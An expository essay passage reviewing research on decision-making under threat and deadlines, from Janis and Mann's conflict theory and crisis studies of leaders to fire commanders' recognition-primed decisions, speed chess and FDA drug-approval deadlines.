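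Researchers could ask the same executives for forecasts every month before, during and after a period of intense competition, and score the forecasts as events unfold. They would also need a comparison group in a more stable industry, because forecasting is harder when a market is changing quickly. Few companies would want such a record of their leaders' mistakes. Governments keep better records, at least of their crises, and historians and psychologists have used them to study how threat affects leaders' judgment.

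## Conflict theory and decisions in political crises

Much of this research builds on a theory that the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann published in 1977. They started from studies of how people react to warnings of floods, tornadoes, air raids and serious illness, and extended the findings to any decision in which someone fears losing something important. In their conflict model, the conflict is within one person, who is drawn toward an option and repelled by it at the same time.

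### Four questions and five patterns

According to Janis and Mann, how someone decides under threat depends on the answers to four questions. *Strategic Organizational Decisions and Stress* (Tait, 1986), a thesis that tested the theory, reproduces the questions as a flowchart in which "no" ends the sequence and "maybe" or "yes" continues it.

1. Is there a serious risk if I carry on as I am? If the mayor thinks the dam always seeps in spring, the answer is no, and the town carries on as before. Janis and Mann call this unconflicted adherence.
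2. Is there a serious risk if I change course? Suppose the engineers suggest lowering the reservoir and the mayor sees no harm in it. The mayor agrees at once, without asking whether the released water will flood a road. This is unconflicted change, in which a person takes the obvious alternative without examining it.
3. Is there any hope of a better solution? Now suppose nobody can lower the reservoir, and evacuating the town means moving frail hospital patients through a storm. If the mayor believes that staying and evacuating are the only options and that both are terrible, the likely result is defensive avoidance, an attempt to escape the painful choice.
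4. Is there enough time to find it? If the mayor thinks there may be a safer plan but expects the dam to fail within the hour, the likely result is hypervigilance. The mayor searches frantically and seizes on whatever seems to promise escape, such as sending everyone down the only road out. With two days left, the mayor is more likely to show vigilance, and will ask about nearer shelters and moving the patients first.

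Janis and Mann considered only vigilance a sound way to decide. That seems too harsh a judgment of unconflicted adherence, because a mayor who correctly judges the spring seepage harmless loses nothing by carrying on.

For decisions under pressure, the important difference is between losing hope and losing time. An extra day would probably help the panicking mayor, who believes there is a better plan to find. It would do little for a mayor who has given up on finding one, and who would probably spend the day avoiding the subject. That mayor needs someone to suggest another option. (An AI company that postpones a release also has to ask what its staff will do with the time.)

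The answers are beliefs and can be wrong. A mayor who wrongly thinks the dam will fail within the hour will panic as much as one who is right. An accurate estimate from the engineers would help the mistaken mayor as much as more time would.

Janis and Mann also tied the patterns to stress, which they expected to rise with the number and importance of the goals a person has to give up. Little stress produces the two unconflicted patterns, moderate stress vigilance, and extreme stress defensive avoidance or hypervigilance. This is another inverted U and, like the general curve, it is easy to confirm after the fact. The four questions are easier to test, because an experimenter can give people more time or more hope and see whether their behavior changes as predicted.

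### Three ways to avoid a decision

Defensive avoidance takes three forms. A mayor who procrastinates waits for another reading from the dam. One who shifts responsibility refers the matter to the governor. In the third, bolstering, the mayor exaggerates the advantages of one option and plays down its risks, perhaps by emphasizing that the dam has held for 60 years.

Policymakers may bolster when outside pressure or a strict deadline prevents them from putting off a choice, according to *The Impact of Crisis-Induced Stress on Decision Making* (George, 1986), a review of research on political leaders. They may also bolster to end their discomfort early, which wastes time they could have used to get more advice. Subordinates who flatter the leader or are equally stressed can make this worse.

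Bolstering can look like a high need for closure because both can end in a quick, confident decision. But someone with a high need for closure wants any definite answer, while someone who bolsters wants to stop worrying about the danger. Showing that person new evidence of the danger could lead to more bolstering if the evidence comes without a way to avoid it.

*Rationality at the Brink* (1978) describes a typical conflict in political crises, in which a leader wants to avoid both a humiliating retreat and war, but any policy that helps with one aim puts the other at risk. When the situation is ambiguous, the leader may interpret it in a way that removes the conflict, for example by deciding that standing firm is also the best way to keep the peace. Sometimes it is the best way, so this kind of self-deception is difficult to spot at the time.

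### What a vigilant process includes

Janis and Mann listed seven things that a vigilant decision-maker does:

1. Looks at a wide range of options.
2. Considers all the goals and values that the choice affects.
3. Weighs the costs, risks and benefits of each option.
4. Searches hard for new information about the options.
5. Takes account of new information and expert advice, even when it counts against the preferred option.
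6. Goes over all the options again before choosing, including those that seemed unacceptable at first.
7. Plans in detail how to carry out the choice, and what to do if the known risks materialize.

They thought of each item as a scale from zero to perhaps ten. The list doesn't include a rule for making the final choice. Weighing and adding would fit it, as Tait points out, but so would other methods.

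Sullenberger would score badly on most of these scales, although he decided well. Janis and Mann partly allowed for this by asking only that people do these things as well as their abilities permit. But a researcher who scores a three-minute decision and a three-week decision on the same scales will mostly measure how much time people had.

### Threatened with electric shocks

In 1987 Giora Keinan tested whether people under threat fail to consider all their options. Keinan had 101 undergraduates solve multiple-choice problems on a computer that let the experimenter follow how they went through the answers. Some were threatened with electric shocks they could control, some with shocks they couldn't, and the rest weren't threatened. Nobody had a time limit.

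The threatened students were more likely to answer before considering all the options (premature closure), and they went through the options less systematically. How students scanned the options was correlated with whether they solved the problems correctly, so incomplete scanning is a plausible reason for mistakes under stress. The correlation doesn't prove this, because students who are good at such problems may also be more orderly.

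Whether students could control the shocks made no difference. This is a little surprising, because in Dickerson and Kemeny's analysis cortisol rose much more when people had no control over the outcome. Perhaps any threat of a shock was enough to distract people.

Researchers often cite Keinan's experiment in support of Janis and Mann, but it only partly fits their theory. The threatened students seemed hypervigilant although they had plenty of time, whereas in the theory a lack of time causes hypervigilance. They may have hurried to get an unpleasant session over with, or a threat may cause hypervigilance even without a deadline. The stress also came from the threat of shocks, not from the choice. Each problem had a right answer, so nobody had to sacrifice one goal for another. Keinan's result is good evidence that a threat shortens and disorganizes a search, but it provides little evidence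 about the role of hope.

Klein and Baradell (1993), in *Relationship of life stress and body consciousness to hypervigilant decision making*, gave Keinan's task to 61 students and examined the stress already in their lives. The more anxious the students were at the time, the worse they did. Their performance also depended on an interaction between recent bad events, anxiety and attention to bodily sensations, but 61 people are too few to establish such a complicated effect.

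Laycock, Schofield and McCall (2024), in *The effects of threat on complex decision-making*, made threat part of the problem by building a virtual-reality version of the card task with profitable and losing decks. Participants tried to escape a collapsing building by repeatedly choosing one of four doors, which moved them nearer to a danger zone or farther away. In their second study, people in a threatening version of the building took longer to improve than people in a neutral version, and were still doing worse at the end. A model fitted to the choices suggested that the threatened group responded more to immediate gains and was less likely to stick with the same door.

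Students in Keinan's experiment stopped looking too early, while people in the virtual building kept switching. Both could count as hypervigilance, because Janis described a hypervigilant person as rapidly shifting between alternatives and then impulsively grabbing one. If the definition covers both, it is hard to find behavior under threat that would count against the theory.

### Asking people how they decide

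Many researchers now study Janis and Mann's patterns with the Melbourne Decision Making Questionnaire, which Mann and colleagues published in 1997. It contains 22 statements, and people say whether each one is very true (2 points), somewhat true (1) or not true of them (0). *Decision-Making Styles, Prosociality, and Behavioral Difficulties in Adolescent Offenders* gives examples from its four scales:

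| Scale | Number of statements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Vigilance | 6 | Likes to gather a good amount of information |
| Hypervigilance | 5 | Feels under a lot of time pressure when deciding |
| Buck-passing | 6 | Lets someone else decide if possible |
| Procrastination | 5 | Delays acting on a decision even after making it |

There are no scales for the unconflicted patterns or for bolstering. The lack of a bolstering scale is serious, though perhaps unavoidable, because people who have talked themselves into an option think they have good reasons for it.

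People's answers to the statements on each scale are only moderately consistent. *Commonalities and differences in trait-like, risky, and utilitarian decision-making styles*, a study of people recovering from heroin addiction and their siblings, found reliabilities between 0.69 and 0.75, around the level researchers usually treat as the minimum. The study used the questionnaire to measure personality traits, but Janis and Mann's theory is mainly about situations. The same mayor could show any of the five patterns depending on the news about the dam.

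The questionnaire can show how people see their own habits. In *The relationship between impulsivity and decision-making styles in individuals with episodic migraine*, people with migraine scored higher than others on hypervigilance, buck-passing and procrastination, but about the same on vigilance. So people can see themselves as both careful and prone to panic, presumably on different occasions. Their answers don't show what they would do on a particular bad day, and people have little reason to admit to being careless.

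### Testing the theory on executives

Tait wrote in 1986 that Janis and Mann's book had more than 200 citations but that nobody had properly tested their conflict theory. The only attempt Tait found, published in 1982, was a survey of 230 people living at three distances from Mount St. Helens while the volcano was threatening to erupt. The researchers expected people closer to the volcano to feel more at risk and so to behave differently, but people felt about equally at risk at all three distances. The researchers still concluded that the theory was right, because everyone seemed worried and was looking for information. Tait reasonably rejected this conclusion, since the survey had no low-risk group for comparison.

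For the thesis, Tait surveyed executives at 263 medium-sized manufacturers that had recently opened or expanded a plant or were planning to. If Janis and Mann were right, the executives who reported moderate stress should have been the most vigilant. Only one of four measures of vigilance, the number of alternatives considered, showed this pattern, and the evidence for it was weak (p < 0.08). Two others rose steadily with stress, and the fourth was unrelated to it. Decision quality didn't peak at moderate stress either.

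The survey is only weak evidence against the theory. Choosing a site for a factory takes months and is unlikely to cause much fear, so the executives may never have reached the stress at which vigilance is supposed to break down. Some were also recalling decisions made up to five years earlier. Stress severe enough to test the theory is more common when war is possible.

### Leaders on the way to war

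In the summer of 1914, a few weeks of diplomacy after the assassination of the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne ended in World War I. The political scientist Ole Holsti analyzed how European leaders' perceptions changed as stress rose. George quotes Holsti's findings that the number of messages grew enormously and that leaders often ignored or rejected information that didn't fit their expectations. Leaders also paid more attention to immediate consequences than to distant ones. They saw their own options and their allies' as few and shrinking, but thought the enemy was fairly free to choose. Holsti argued that, as a result, they felt less responsible for what happened.

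This looks like lost hope followed by defensive avoidance, with leaders shifting responsibility to the enemy. But the documents may not show what the leaders thought. A minister who writes that only the other side can prevent war may believe it, or may be pressuring the other side or preparing an excuse.

Another approach is to measure how complex a leader's reasoning is. George recommends work by Peter Suedfeld and Philip Tetlock, who in 1977 studied "integrative complexity", meaning how far a person recognizes several sides of an issue and connects them. Researchers can score the same person's letters and speeches before and during a crisis, so they don't need to compare leaders with students. They can also remove names and dates to make it harder for scorers to tell how the crisis ended. However, a leader may speak simply in public to deter an enemy while reasoning carefully in private,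 and a speechwriter may have chosen the words.

Michael Brecher used Janis and Mann's theory to study Israeli decisions in the crises of 1967 and 1973, both of which ended in war. According to Tait, Brecher had two people code descriptions of the crises, and their agreement was good (0.85). The leaders considered their alternatives more carefully as stress rose to a moderate level, and less carefully once it became intense. This matches the curve Janis and Mann predicted, but the evidence comes from only two crises in one country. A separate study of the 1967 crisis by Stein and Tanter found that the quality of Israeli decisions was mixed.

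According to George, a deeper problem is that researchers have no direct measure of how stressed a particular leader was. They can't easily tell moderate stress from acute stress, so they can't say where on the curve a decision belongs. Judging stress by how dangerous the situation was ignores how differently people react to danger, and judging it by how the leader behaved is circular, because the behavior is what stress is supposed to explain.

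### Scoring presidents' decisions

In *Decision Making during International Crises*, Herek, Janis and Huth (1987) asked whether a good decision process leads to a good result, without examining stress. They studied decisions by US presidents in 19 international crises between 1945 and 1975, looking for Janis and Mann's seven symptoms of a defective process. Outside experts rated how each crisis had affected vital US interests and the level of international conflict. Crises in which the process showed many symptoms tended to end worse for the United States and were more likely to increase conflict.

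Using outside experts was sensible because nobody then rated both the process and the outcome. But everyone involved could know how each crisis had ended, including the historians whose accounts Herek and colleagues relied on. Investigators search the files for ignored warnings after a disaster, but few people look after a success, so similar warnings may go unnoticed. This could make bad outcomes appear to follow bad decisions even if the quality of the process made no difference.

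Welch (1989), in *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered*, re-examined the best documented of the 19 cases, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. Welch argued that newer evidence showed that the sources Herek and colleagues used were incomplete, and questioned their criteria as well as their conclusions. Herek, Janis and Huth (1989) replied in the same issue of the journal, in *Quality of U.S. Decision Making during the Cuban Missile Crisis*. If experts can disagree this much about the best documented crisis, the scores for the other 18, which are less well documented, are probably less reliable.

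Nineteen cases are also too few to estimate the relationship between process and outcome precisely. A correlation of 0.6 would be strong, but its 95% confidence interval would run from 0.20 to 0.83. The real uncertainty is larger because the crises aren't independent. Only six presidents held office in those 30 years, and each brought the same habits and many of the same advisers to one crisis after another.

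*The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making* (Schafer and Crichlow, 2002) repeated the analysis with 31 decisions made between 1975 and 1993, rated by 21 foreign policy experts. Better information processing again went with better outcomes for national interests and for the level of conflict. Outcomes were also related to how the decision-making group was organized. Features of the situation made very little difference to the outcomes or to how well the group processed information.

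That last result bears on an objection to the 1987 study, that some crises are easier than others. A president with plenty of time and a weak opponent can consult everyone and will probably get a good result even if the consultation contributes nothing. This objection is much weaker if the situation hardly matters. But the same result is a problem for Janis and Mann, who thought that the threat, the time available and the hope of a solution largely determine how people decide. Schafer and Crichlow's coding may also have been too crude to capture what made some situations harder.

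An earlier study, *Antecedents of groupthink* (1996), reanalyzed the original 19 crises to find the sources of error. Groupthink is Janis's term for a close-knit group coping with stress by seeking agreement instead of thinking critically. The study identified five conditions associated with poor information processing: no tradition of impartial leadership, no tradition of methodical procedures, an inflated opinion of the group, closed-mindedness and pressure to agree. A government can address the first two before a crisis. However, coders who know that a decision ended badly may more readily see the group as arrogant or closed-minded.

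None of these studies can rule out the effect of luck on outcomes. All the Cold War confrontations between the United States and the Soviet Union ended without open war between them, and George thinks this was mainly because both feared nuclear war. That fear could have kept some badly made decisions from leading to war. With so few crises, a single accident at sea or in the air could also have given a carefully made decision one of the worst outcomes in the data.

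### Crises that leaders handled well

Brecher's larger project on many crises found that decision quality often improved under pressure or stayed acceptable in important respects. The Cuban missile crisis is the usual American example. President Kennedy's adviser Theodore Sorensen wrote afterward that fatigue "can numb the good sense as well as the senses". A senior Kennedy administration official told George in 1984 that two important members of the president's advisory group had been unable to cope, becoming passive and failing to do their jobs. Their colleagues noticed and took over their duties, and most accounts still rate the group's performance highly.

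Other leaders have visibly broken down. Stalin seems to have become depressed for a time after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941, and the British prime minister Anthony Eden came close to physical and emotional collapse after the Suez invasion failed in 1956. Before the 1967 war, the Israeli army's chief of staff, Yitzhak Rabin, had to step aside briefly because of stress or nicotine poisoning. Colleagues can work around a visible breakdown, but George worried more about effects that are harder to notice, such as overlooking an option or dismissing an unwelcome report, because the person still seems to be functioning normally.

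A leader can also begin badly and recover. When Harry Truman heard in 1950 that China had intervened in the Korean War, he first blamed his Republican opponents, then settled down to deal with the crisis. George argues that a brief retreat like this can give people time to collect themselves before they face the problem. It works only if the crisis allows them that time.

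## Experts who decide against the clock

A president may face only a few international crises in a term, while a fire officer may go to hundreds of house fires. If practice lets people recognize what to do without working it out, a deadline should harm experts less than novices, because experts need less time to decide.

The psychologist Gary Klein developed the best-known version of this idea by studying fire officers. *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988), a report for the US Army, examined 32 difficult incidents, nearly all of them fires. The researchers interviewed 26 officers with an average of 23 years' experience.

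### How fire commanders decide

Klein and his colleagues had expected commanders under time pressure to compare perhaps two options. They identified 156 moments at which a commander could have done at least two different things. In 127 of them, the commander recognized a familiar kind of situation and knew what to do. Commanders compared options in only 18 cases, and in the other 11 they had to invent a response. The commanders made 78% of the decisions in under a minute.

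Klein and colleagues called their account the recognition-primed decision model. It has four steps:

1. Recognize the situation. The commander matches the scene to a type learned from earlier fires, which also tells the commander what to aim for, which cues matter and what should happen next.
2. Recall an action. Each type comes with a rough queue of actions, with the usual one first.
3. Imagine carrying it out. The commander pictures the action step by step, looking for what could go wrong.
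4. Use it, adjust it or reject it. If the commander rejects it, the next action in the queue gets the same treatment.

One commander arrived at a highway overpass where a semi-conscious woman was hanging from the supports of a sign, with two firefighters holding on to her. The usual rescue harness straps on from the front, and she was face down. The commander imagined turning her over, saw that this would endanger her and the crew, and rejected the harness. A second standard device had the same problem, and he couldn't think of a simple way to adapt it. Then he remembered the ladder belt, which firefighters wear to clip themselves to a ladder. It has one buckle and can go on from behind. This took less than a minute, and he never compared one option with another.

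The belt was made for sturdy people in thick coats, and the woman slipped through it. Luckily, a ladder crew below caught her. The commander realized only afterward that he could have tied a rope to her wrists. Someone who takes the first option that seems workable will miss a better one that doesn't come to mind. But listing every option might have taken longer than the woman could hold on.

Recognition also lets experts notice when something is wrong. In another case, a lieutenant's crew entered a burning house for what seemed to be a routine fire and sprayed what looked like its source. The water had less effect than it should have, and the house became very hot and strangely quiet. The lieutenant didn't know why, but ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The main fire had been in the basement. The lieutenant credited a "sixth sense", but Klein and colleagues thought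 it more likely that the heat, the quiet and the water's weak effect didn't fit any pattern the lieutenant knew.

Commanders weighed options more often when they had no familiar pattern to match. One fire, at an oil pumping station, burned for almost a week and was unlike anything the local firefighters had seen. Commanders compared or invented options in 12 of the 22 decisions there, against 17 of 134 in other incidents. Unfamiliarity is probably part of the reason, but they also had more time and usually decided in groups.

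### What the interviews cannot show

Each interview took about two hours. The officer told the story from beginning to end, then the interviewers built a timeline and asked about the options at each point. They looked first for signs that the officer had deliberately weighed alternatives, and accepted other descriptions only when they found none. The main finding is more believable because they were looking for the opposite.

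But officers may forget options they considered for two seconds and dropped, and 13 of the 32 incidents were more than a year old. Sullenberger remembered keeping a safe airspeed, but the flight recorder showed otherwise. The true share of decisions involving only one option may therefore be lower than the interviews suggest.

The researchers also had a lot of influence over what counted as a decision. Officers usually couldn't name any alternative to what they had done, so the interviewers asked what a foolish novice might have tried, and sometimes suggested options themselves. The more of these moments they counted as decisions, the less often officers would seem to have compared options. The researchers did not formally check whether different coders would classify the same decision the same way.

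For questions about time pressure, the most serious limit of Klein and colleagues' study is that it didn't score how good the commanders' decisions were. The researchers studied how commanders decided and found some errors of judgment. They also had no novices to compare with the experts, and no record of the same experts deciding with more time. Their model explains how an expert could decide well in a minute, but the interviews can't show how much better the expert would decide with more time.

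### Chess at different speeds

Chess players have ratings, computers can judge their moves, and tournaments use different time limits. Under the usual Elo rating system, a player's expected score is 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), where *d* is the player's rating minus the opponent's. A player rated 100 points higher should score about 64%.

In the 1970s, Chase and Simon estimated that chess masters can recognize 50,000 to 100,000 patterns of pieces. If their skill is mostly recognition, playing fast should hurt their play only a little. *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search* reports that a top grandmaster's rated skill was only slightly lower when he played about six grandmasters at once than in tournaments, where he had much more time per move. Other researchers have cited a 1988 study of speed chess by Calderwood, Klein and Crandall as evidence that tight time limits do little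 harm to experts.

In *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance*, Burns studied blitz games, in which each player has about five minutes. People who are good at slow chess tend to be good at blitz too, but this doesn't show that they play as well at speed, because both players are short of time and everyone could play much worse without changing who beats whom. Blitz also allows some slower thinking, as *There Is Time for Calculation in Speed Chess* (2016) argues. The grandmaster playing six opponents is better evidence, but he was one exceptional player.

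Van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas tested the idea more directly in *The effects of time pressure on chess skill* (2007), using games from an online server and world championship matches. In both, differences in skill predicted results less well as time limits got tighter. As a made-up example, if a 100-point rating advantage counted for only 50 points in fast games, the stronger player's expected score would fall from 64% to 57%. Van Harreveld and colleagues concluded that slow thinking matters at least as much to strong players as to weak ones.

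In chess, the gap in results between strong and weak players narrowed as the clock sped up. This is a problem for the claim that pressure harms experts less, because the gap would have widened if pressure hurt weak players more. Part of the narrowing may be luck, since one blunder can decide a game and hurried players blunder more. But Chabris and Hearst found in 2003 that even grandmasters blunder more when hurried, so pressure does hurt strong players somewhat.

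Some evidence points the other way. In *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?* (2022), players of three skill levels chose moves in set positions. The less skilled players had more trouble with short-term tactics than with long-term strategy, especially under time pressure. This finding and the one from game results may both be right, because set positions measure the quality of single choices, while game results depend on many moves by both players.

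Chess experts under time pressure probably still play far better than equally rushed novices. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies showing that both groups tend to make better moves with more time. Whether time pressure hurts experts less than novices is unsettled, and may depend on the kind of position.

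### Why quick moves are often the better ones

A recent finding seems to contradict this. In *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions*, Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2026) analyzed more than 215,000 moves from about 3,600 chess games between professionals rated at least 2,500. They used Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human player, to find the best move in each position, and checked whether the player had chosen it. They left out each player's first 15 moves, which professionals often play from memory.

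In chess games with at least two hours per player, each extra minute a player spent on a move was associated with a 1.8-percentage-point lower chance of playing the best move. The pattern was the same in faster games. Sunde and colleagues compared moves by the same player in the same game and controlled for the time left on the clock, how much searching the chess engine Stockfish needed, and how far the best move was ahead of the second best.

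The players chose how long to think, so their results don't justify the subtitle of LMU's press release *Complex decisions* (2026), "The faster the better". Suppose half of a player's positions are easy and half are hard. The player spends one minute on each easy position and finds the best move 80% of the time. On the hard ones, the player thinks for ten minutes and finds it 40% of the time, but would have found it only 25% of the time in one minute. One-minute moves would then succeed twice as often as ten-minute moves, yet limiting every move to one minute would lower the player's overall success rate from 60% to 52.5%.

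Sunde and colleagues tried to remove this problem by accounting for difficulty, but a position that is easy for a computer can confuse a person. The result held when they also used a program trained to imitate human players. But that program played at a rating of 1,900, far below the professionals, and no general measure can capture what confuses a particular player in a particular game. Sunde and colleagues think that long thought probably reflects how hard the position felt. An extended drift-diffusion model, in which people are unsure how good the options are, predicts the same pattern. The same caution applies to any finding that faster-deciding companies do better.

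Russek and colleagues found good evidence that chess players think longer about positions where thinking helps more. They analyzed over 12 million online games and compared the move the chess engine Stockfish chose after a very shallow search with the one it chose after a deep search. They used the difference in the chance of winning between the two moves to measure how much thinking could help. In ten-minute games, players took about 6.7 seconds longer when thinking could add 40 percentage points to their chance of winning than when it could add nothing. Stronger players were somewhat better at matching their time to the benefit of thinking, so part of their skill lies in knowing when to think longer.

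The effect of time left on the clock is harder to work out. An earlier draft, *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter, 2022), reported that more time left was associated with slightly worse moves, but with slightly better ones after accounting for thinking time and difficulty. In the 2026 analysis of slow games, 30 extra minutes on the clock was associated with about a 2.4-point higher chance of playing the best move.

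Even that gain may not come from having more time. A player who spends two minutes on a move probably finds it fairly easy if they have an hour left, but very hard if they have only five minutes. Comparing moves that took equally long can therefore make a full clock look more helpful than it is. Comparing games with different time limits avoids this problem, so it gives better evidence about deadlines than comparing fast and slow moves within a game.

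### When to trust a quick judgment

Klein admired expert intuition, while the psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong. They expected to disagree, but over several years of working together they mostly agreed. Their paper *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) concluded that people develop reliable intuition only if their environment is regular enough to contain cues that indicate what will happen, and if they can learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* describes a consensus since the 1990s that expertise in decisions emerges only under specifiable conditions.

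Feeling sure of a judgment does not make it reliable. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt certain that he could tell who would do well. The training school's results showed that his assessments were nearly worthless, but he went on feeling just as certain. In 1992, James Shanteau also included personnel selection in a list of occupations in which experienced people perform poorly. An experienced hiring manager therefore has less reason to trust a first impression than an equally experienced fire officer.

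House fires give officers reliable cues and a chance to learn from them. If the water is reaching the source of the fire, the smoke should turn whitish within 30 to 60 seconds, so an officer soon finds out whether they guessed the source correctly. But that officer may have little useful intuition about a skyscraper with damaged heat shielding, because few people have ever seen one burn.

Chess meets the conditions even better. The rules never change, players get a result within hours, and a computer can then show them their mistakes. Becoming a master takes roughly 10,000 hours of this practice.

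When an executive has to approve a new kind of product, some cues from older products may still apply, but nobody knows which ones. The executive may make only a few such decisions, and serious faults can take months or years to appear. The feedback is also one-sided, because an approved product that fails will attract attention, while nobody learns whether a rejected one would have been safe. If a fault rarely causes harm, several bad approvals in a row can look like good judgment. Kahneman and Klein cite a worse case of misleading feedback, an early 20th-century doctor who was good at predicting which patients would get typhoid. He was infecting them himself by feeling their tongues without washing his hands in between.

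The executive may still be skilled at parts of the job, such as spotting a badly designed test or telling when an engineer is unsure. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise", which they think is common. The danger is that skill in those parts also makes the executive confident in judging whether the product is safe, which they have had little chance to learn.

A tight deadline makes this worse by pushing the executive to treat the product as a familiar type and respond in the usual way. The most useful skill here is noticing that the case is not typical, as the officer in the burning house did. The firefighters at the pumping station brought in consultants once the problem exceeded their expertise, but they had most of a week to do it.

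## Deadlines in drug approval, patent examination and science

A reviewer who approves a new medicine may wait years to find out whether it was a mistake. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, a review of how treatments move from animals to people, cites a study in which only half of new black-box warnings, the most serious kind on a US drug label, came within seven years of a drug's launch. Over 25 years, a drug had a 20% chance of getting such a warning or leaving the market.

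This delay is hard on reviewers but useful to researchers, who can look up when each drug was approved and whether it later turned out to be dangerous. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues noted in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012) that researchers rarely have any measure of how good a government agency's decisions were. But their data cover only approved drugs, so the data are much better suited to studying the harm from haste than the harm from caution.

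### The 1992 deadlines

Since 1992, a US law has required drug companies to pay fees to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides what medicines they can sell. In return, the FDA promised to review "priority" drugs, which offer a significant improvement over existing treatments, within six months and other drugs within 12. Since 1997 the limit for other drugs has been 10 months. The FDA has to meet the deadline for 90% of applications, and Carpenter and colleagues say that missing this target could have cost it tens of millions of dollars in fees.

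The deadlines clearly affected the timing of FDA drug approvals. Carpenter and colleagues studied 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008 and estimated how likely a drug still under review was to be approved in each month. Under the six-month deadline, approval was about eight times as likely in the sixth month as in the fourth, and almost 12 times less likely in the eighth month than in the sixth. There was no such peak before 1992. For other drugs, the peak came in the twelfth month under the 12-month deadline and in the tenth month once the deadline moved to 10 months. It is hard to see what else could have moved the peak when the deadline changed.

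Bunching doesn't prove that reviewers rushed. Some who would have finished in the fourth month without a deadline might have used the two extra months it allowed, and those drugs would have received more attention than before the deadline existed.

### Were the hurried drugs less safe?

In March 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that 14% of drugs the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline later had severe safety problems (a black-box warning or withdrawal from the market), compared with 3% of other drugs. The FDA found mistakes in their data. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, Carpenter admitted leaving out "four or five" warnings but said many were also missing from the FDA's own records. In the corrected data, 15% of the 88 drugs approved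 near a deadline had severe problems, compared with 5% of the 226 others.

Those percentages work out to 13 drugs in the deadline group and about 11 in the other group. The odds of a severe problem were about 3.4 times as high near a deadline, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.5 to 8. A dispute over a handful of warnings mattered so much because moving four of the 13 drugs to the other group would change the rates to 11% and 7%, a gap that could easily be chance.

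In the 2012 paper, Carpenter and colleagues studied 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007, controlling for the disease, the year, the company's experience, the drug's novelty and whether it had priority review. Drugs approved just before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a later black-box warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal, though the confidence interval for withdrawals ran from 1.5 to more than 30.

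Hard cases may take longest, as with chess moves. If reviewers waited until the deadline because they had doubts about a drug, the drug's problems could explain both the timing of its approval and the later harm. Carpenter and colleagues tried to address this by comparing deadline drugs with similar drugs approved at other times, and with drugs approved at the same stage of review before 1992. Both comparisons supported their conclusion. However, the researchers could match drugs only on measurable features, which don't include reviewers' private doubts.

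Carpenter and colleagues also suggested that deadlines harm the last part of the review, when the FDA consults outside advisers and settles the label, which tells doctors what dose to give and who shouldn't take the drug. In a 2003 report, government inspectors worried that the deadlines encouraged a "rush to finalize drug labels at the end of the process". Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs reviewed under deadlines were less likely to go before an advisory committee than drugs reviewed without them. Drugs approved just before a deadline also seemed less likely to go before a committee than drugs approved at other times, but this difference was statistically significant in only one of two models.

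Carpenter and colleagues consider this explanation plausible but haven't tested it. If it is right, the reviewers adapted badly, because they cut the steps that came last, whether or not those were the least useful. A drug that is safe at one dose and with a clear warning can be dangerous at another dose or without the warning.

Clark Nardinelli, an FDA economist who had challenged the 2008 figures, also disputed the 2012 paper. He and his co-authors, Schick and Lanthier, argued in *Time Enough for Safety* that the 2012 paper contained clear errors and ignored obvious alternative explanations. After correcting the data and allowing for those explanations, they found that the link between deadlines and safety problems was "neither robust nor statistically significant".

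That doesn't show that deadlines are harmless. If the true rates of severe problems were 10% near a deadline and 5% otherwise, a comparison of 88 drugs near a deadline with 226 others would find a statistically significant difference only about 30% of the time. As with the small stress experiments, any effect that such a study does find may be exaggerated. The FDA was defending its record and Carpenter his research, so neither side was neutral. The deadlines may well have made some approvals less safe, but probably by less than the threefold difference in the corrected figures.

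### Deadlines that nobody set

Reviewers also seem to hurry before dates that have no official importance. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, studied more than 8,000 drug approvals in the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea. December accounted for 15% of approvals in the United States and 21% elsewhere, compared with the 8% or so expected if approvals were spread evenly over the year. Approvals were also about 50% higher in the last ten days of a month than in the rest of the month. They rose before Thanksgiving only in the United States and before Lunar New Year only in Asia.

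Cohen and colleagues could find no calendar-year quota at any of these regulators. The FDA reports its output for a year that ends in September, so reviewers trying to improve the official figures would hurry in September. Cohen and colleagues think reviewers want to clear their pending work before the new year or a holiday. If so, reviewers are under time pressure without a time constraint, since they could often finish in January without breaking any rule.

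Drugs approved in December went on to have about 20% more reports of adverse effects, in both the United States and Europe. Doctors, patients and manufacturers send in these reports, and a popular drug gets more of them however safe it is. When Cohen and colleagues accounted for the number of US prescriptions, drugs approved in December still had more reports.

They also tested whether something other than haste could explain the difference:

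- **Regulators might save their hardest cases for December.** But December drugs were no more novel than others, in their chemistry or in the part of the body's machinery they acted on, and they hadn't been under review for unusually long.
- **Companies might time risky applications to reach reviewers in a busy month.** Cohen and colleagues worked out when each US application was due for a decision. No more applications than usual were due in December, and the drugs due then had no more adverse effects than others.
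- **The harm should be greater when reviewers are busier.** In years when December's share of approvals was nine percentage points higher, each December drug had about 10% more reports.

The surge in approvals is well established, but the evidence of harm is weaker. In the strictest comparison of US drugs, the December effect just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Drugs approved in the week before Thanksgiving have more than twice as many reports as other drugs, which is an implausibly large effect. Few drugs are approved in any one week, so a couple of unusual ones may have produced most of this effect.

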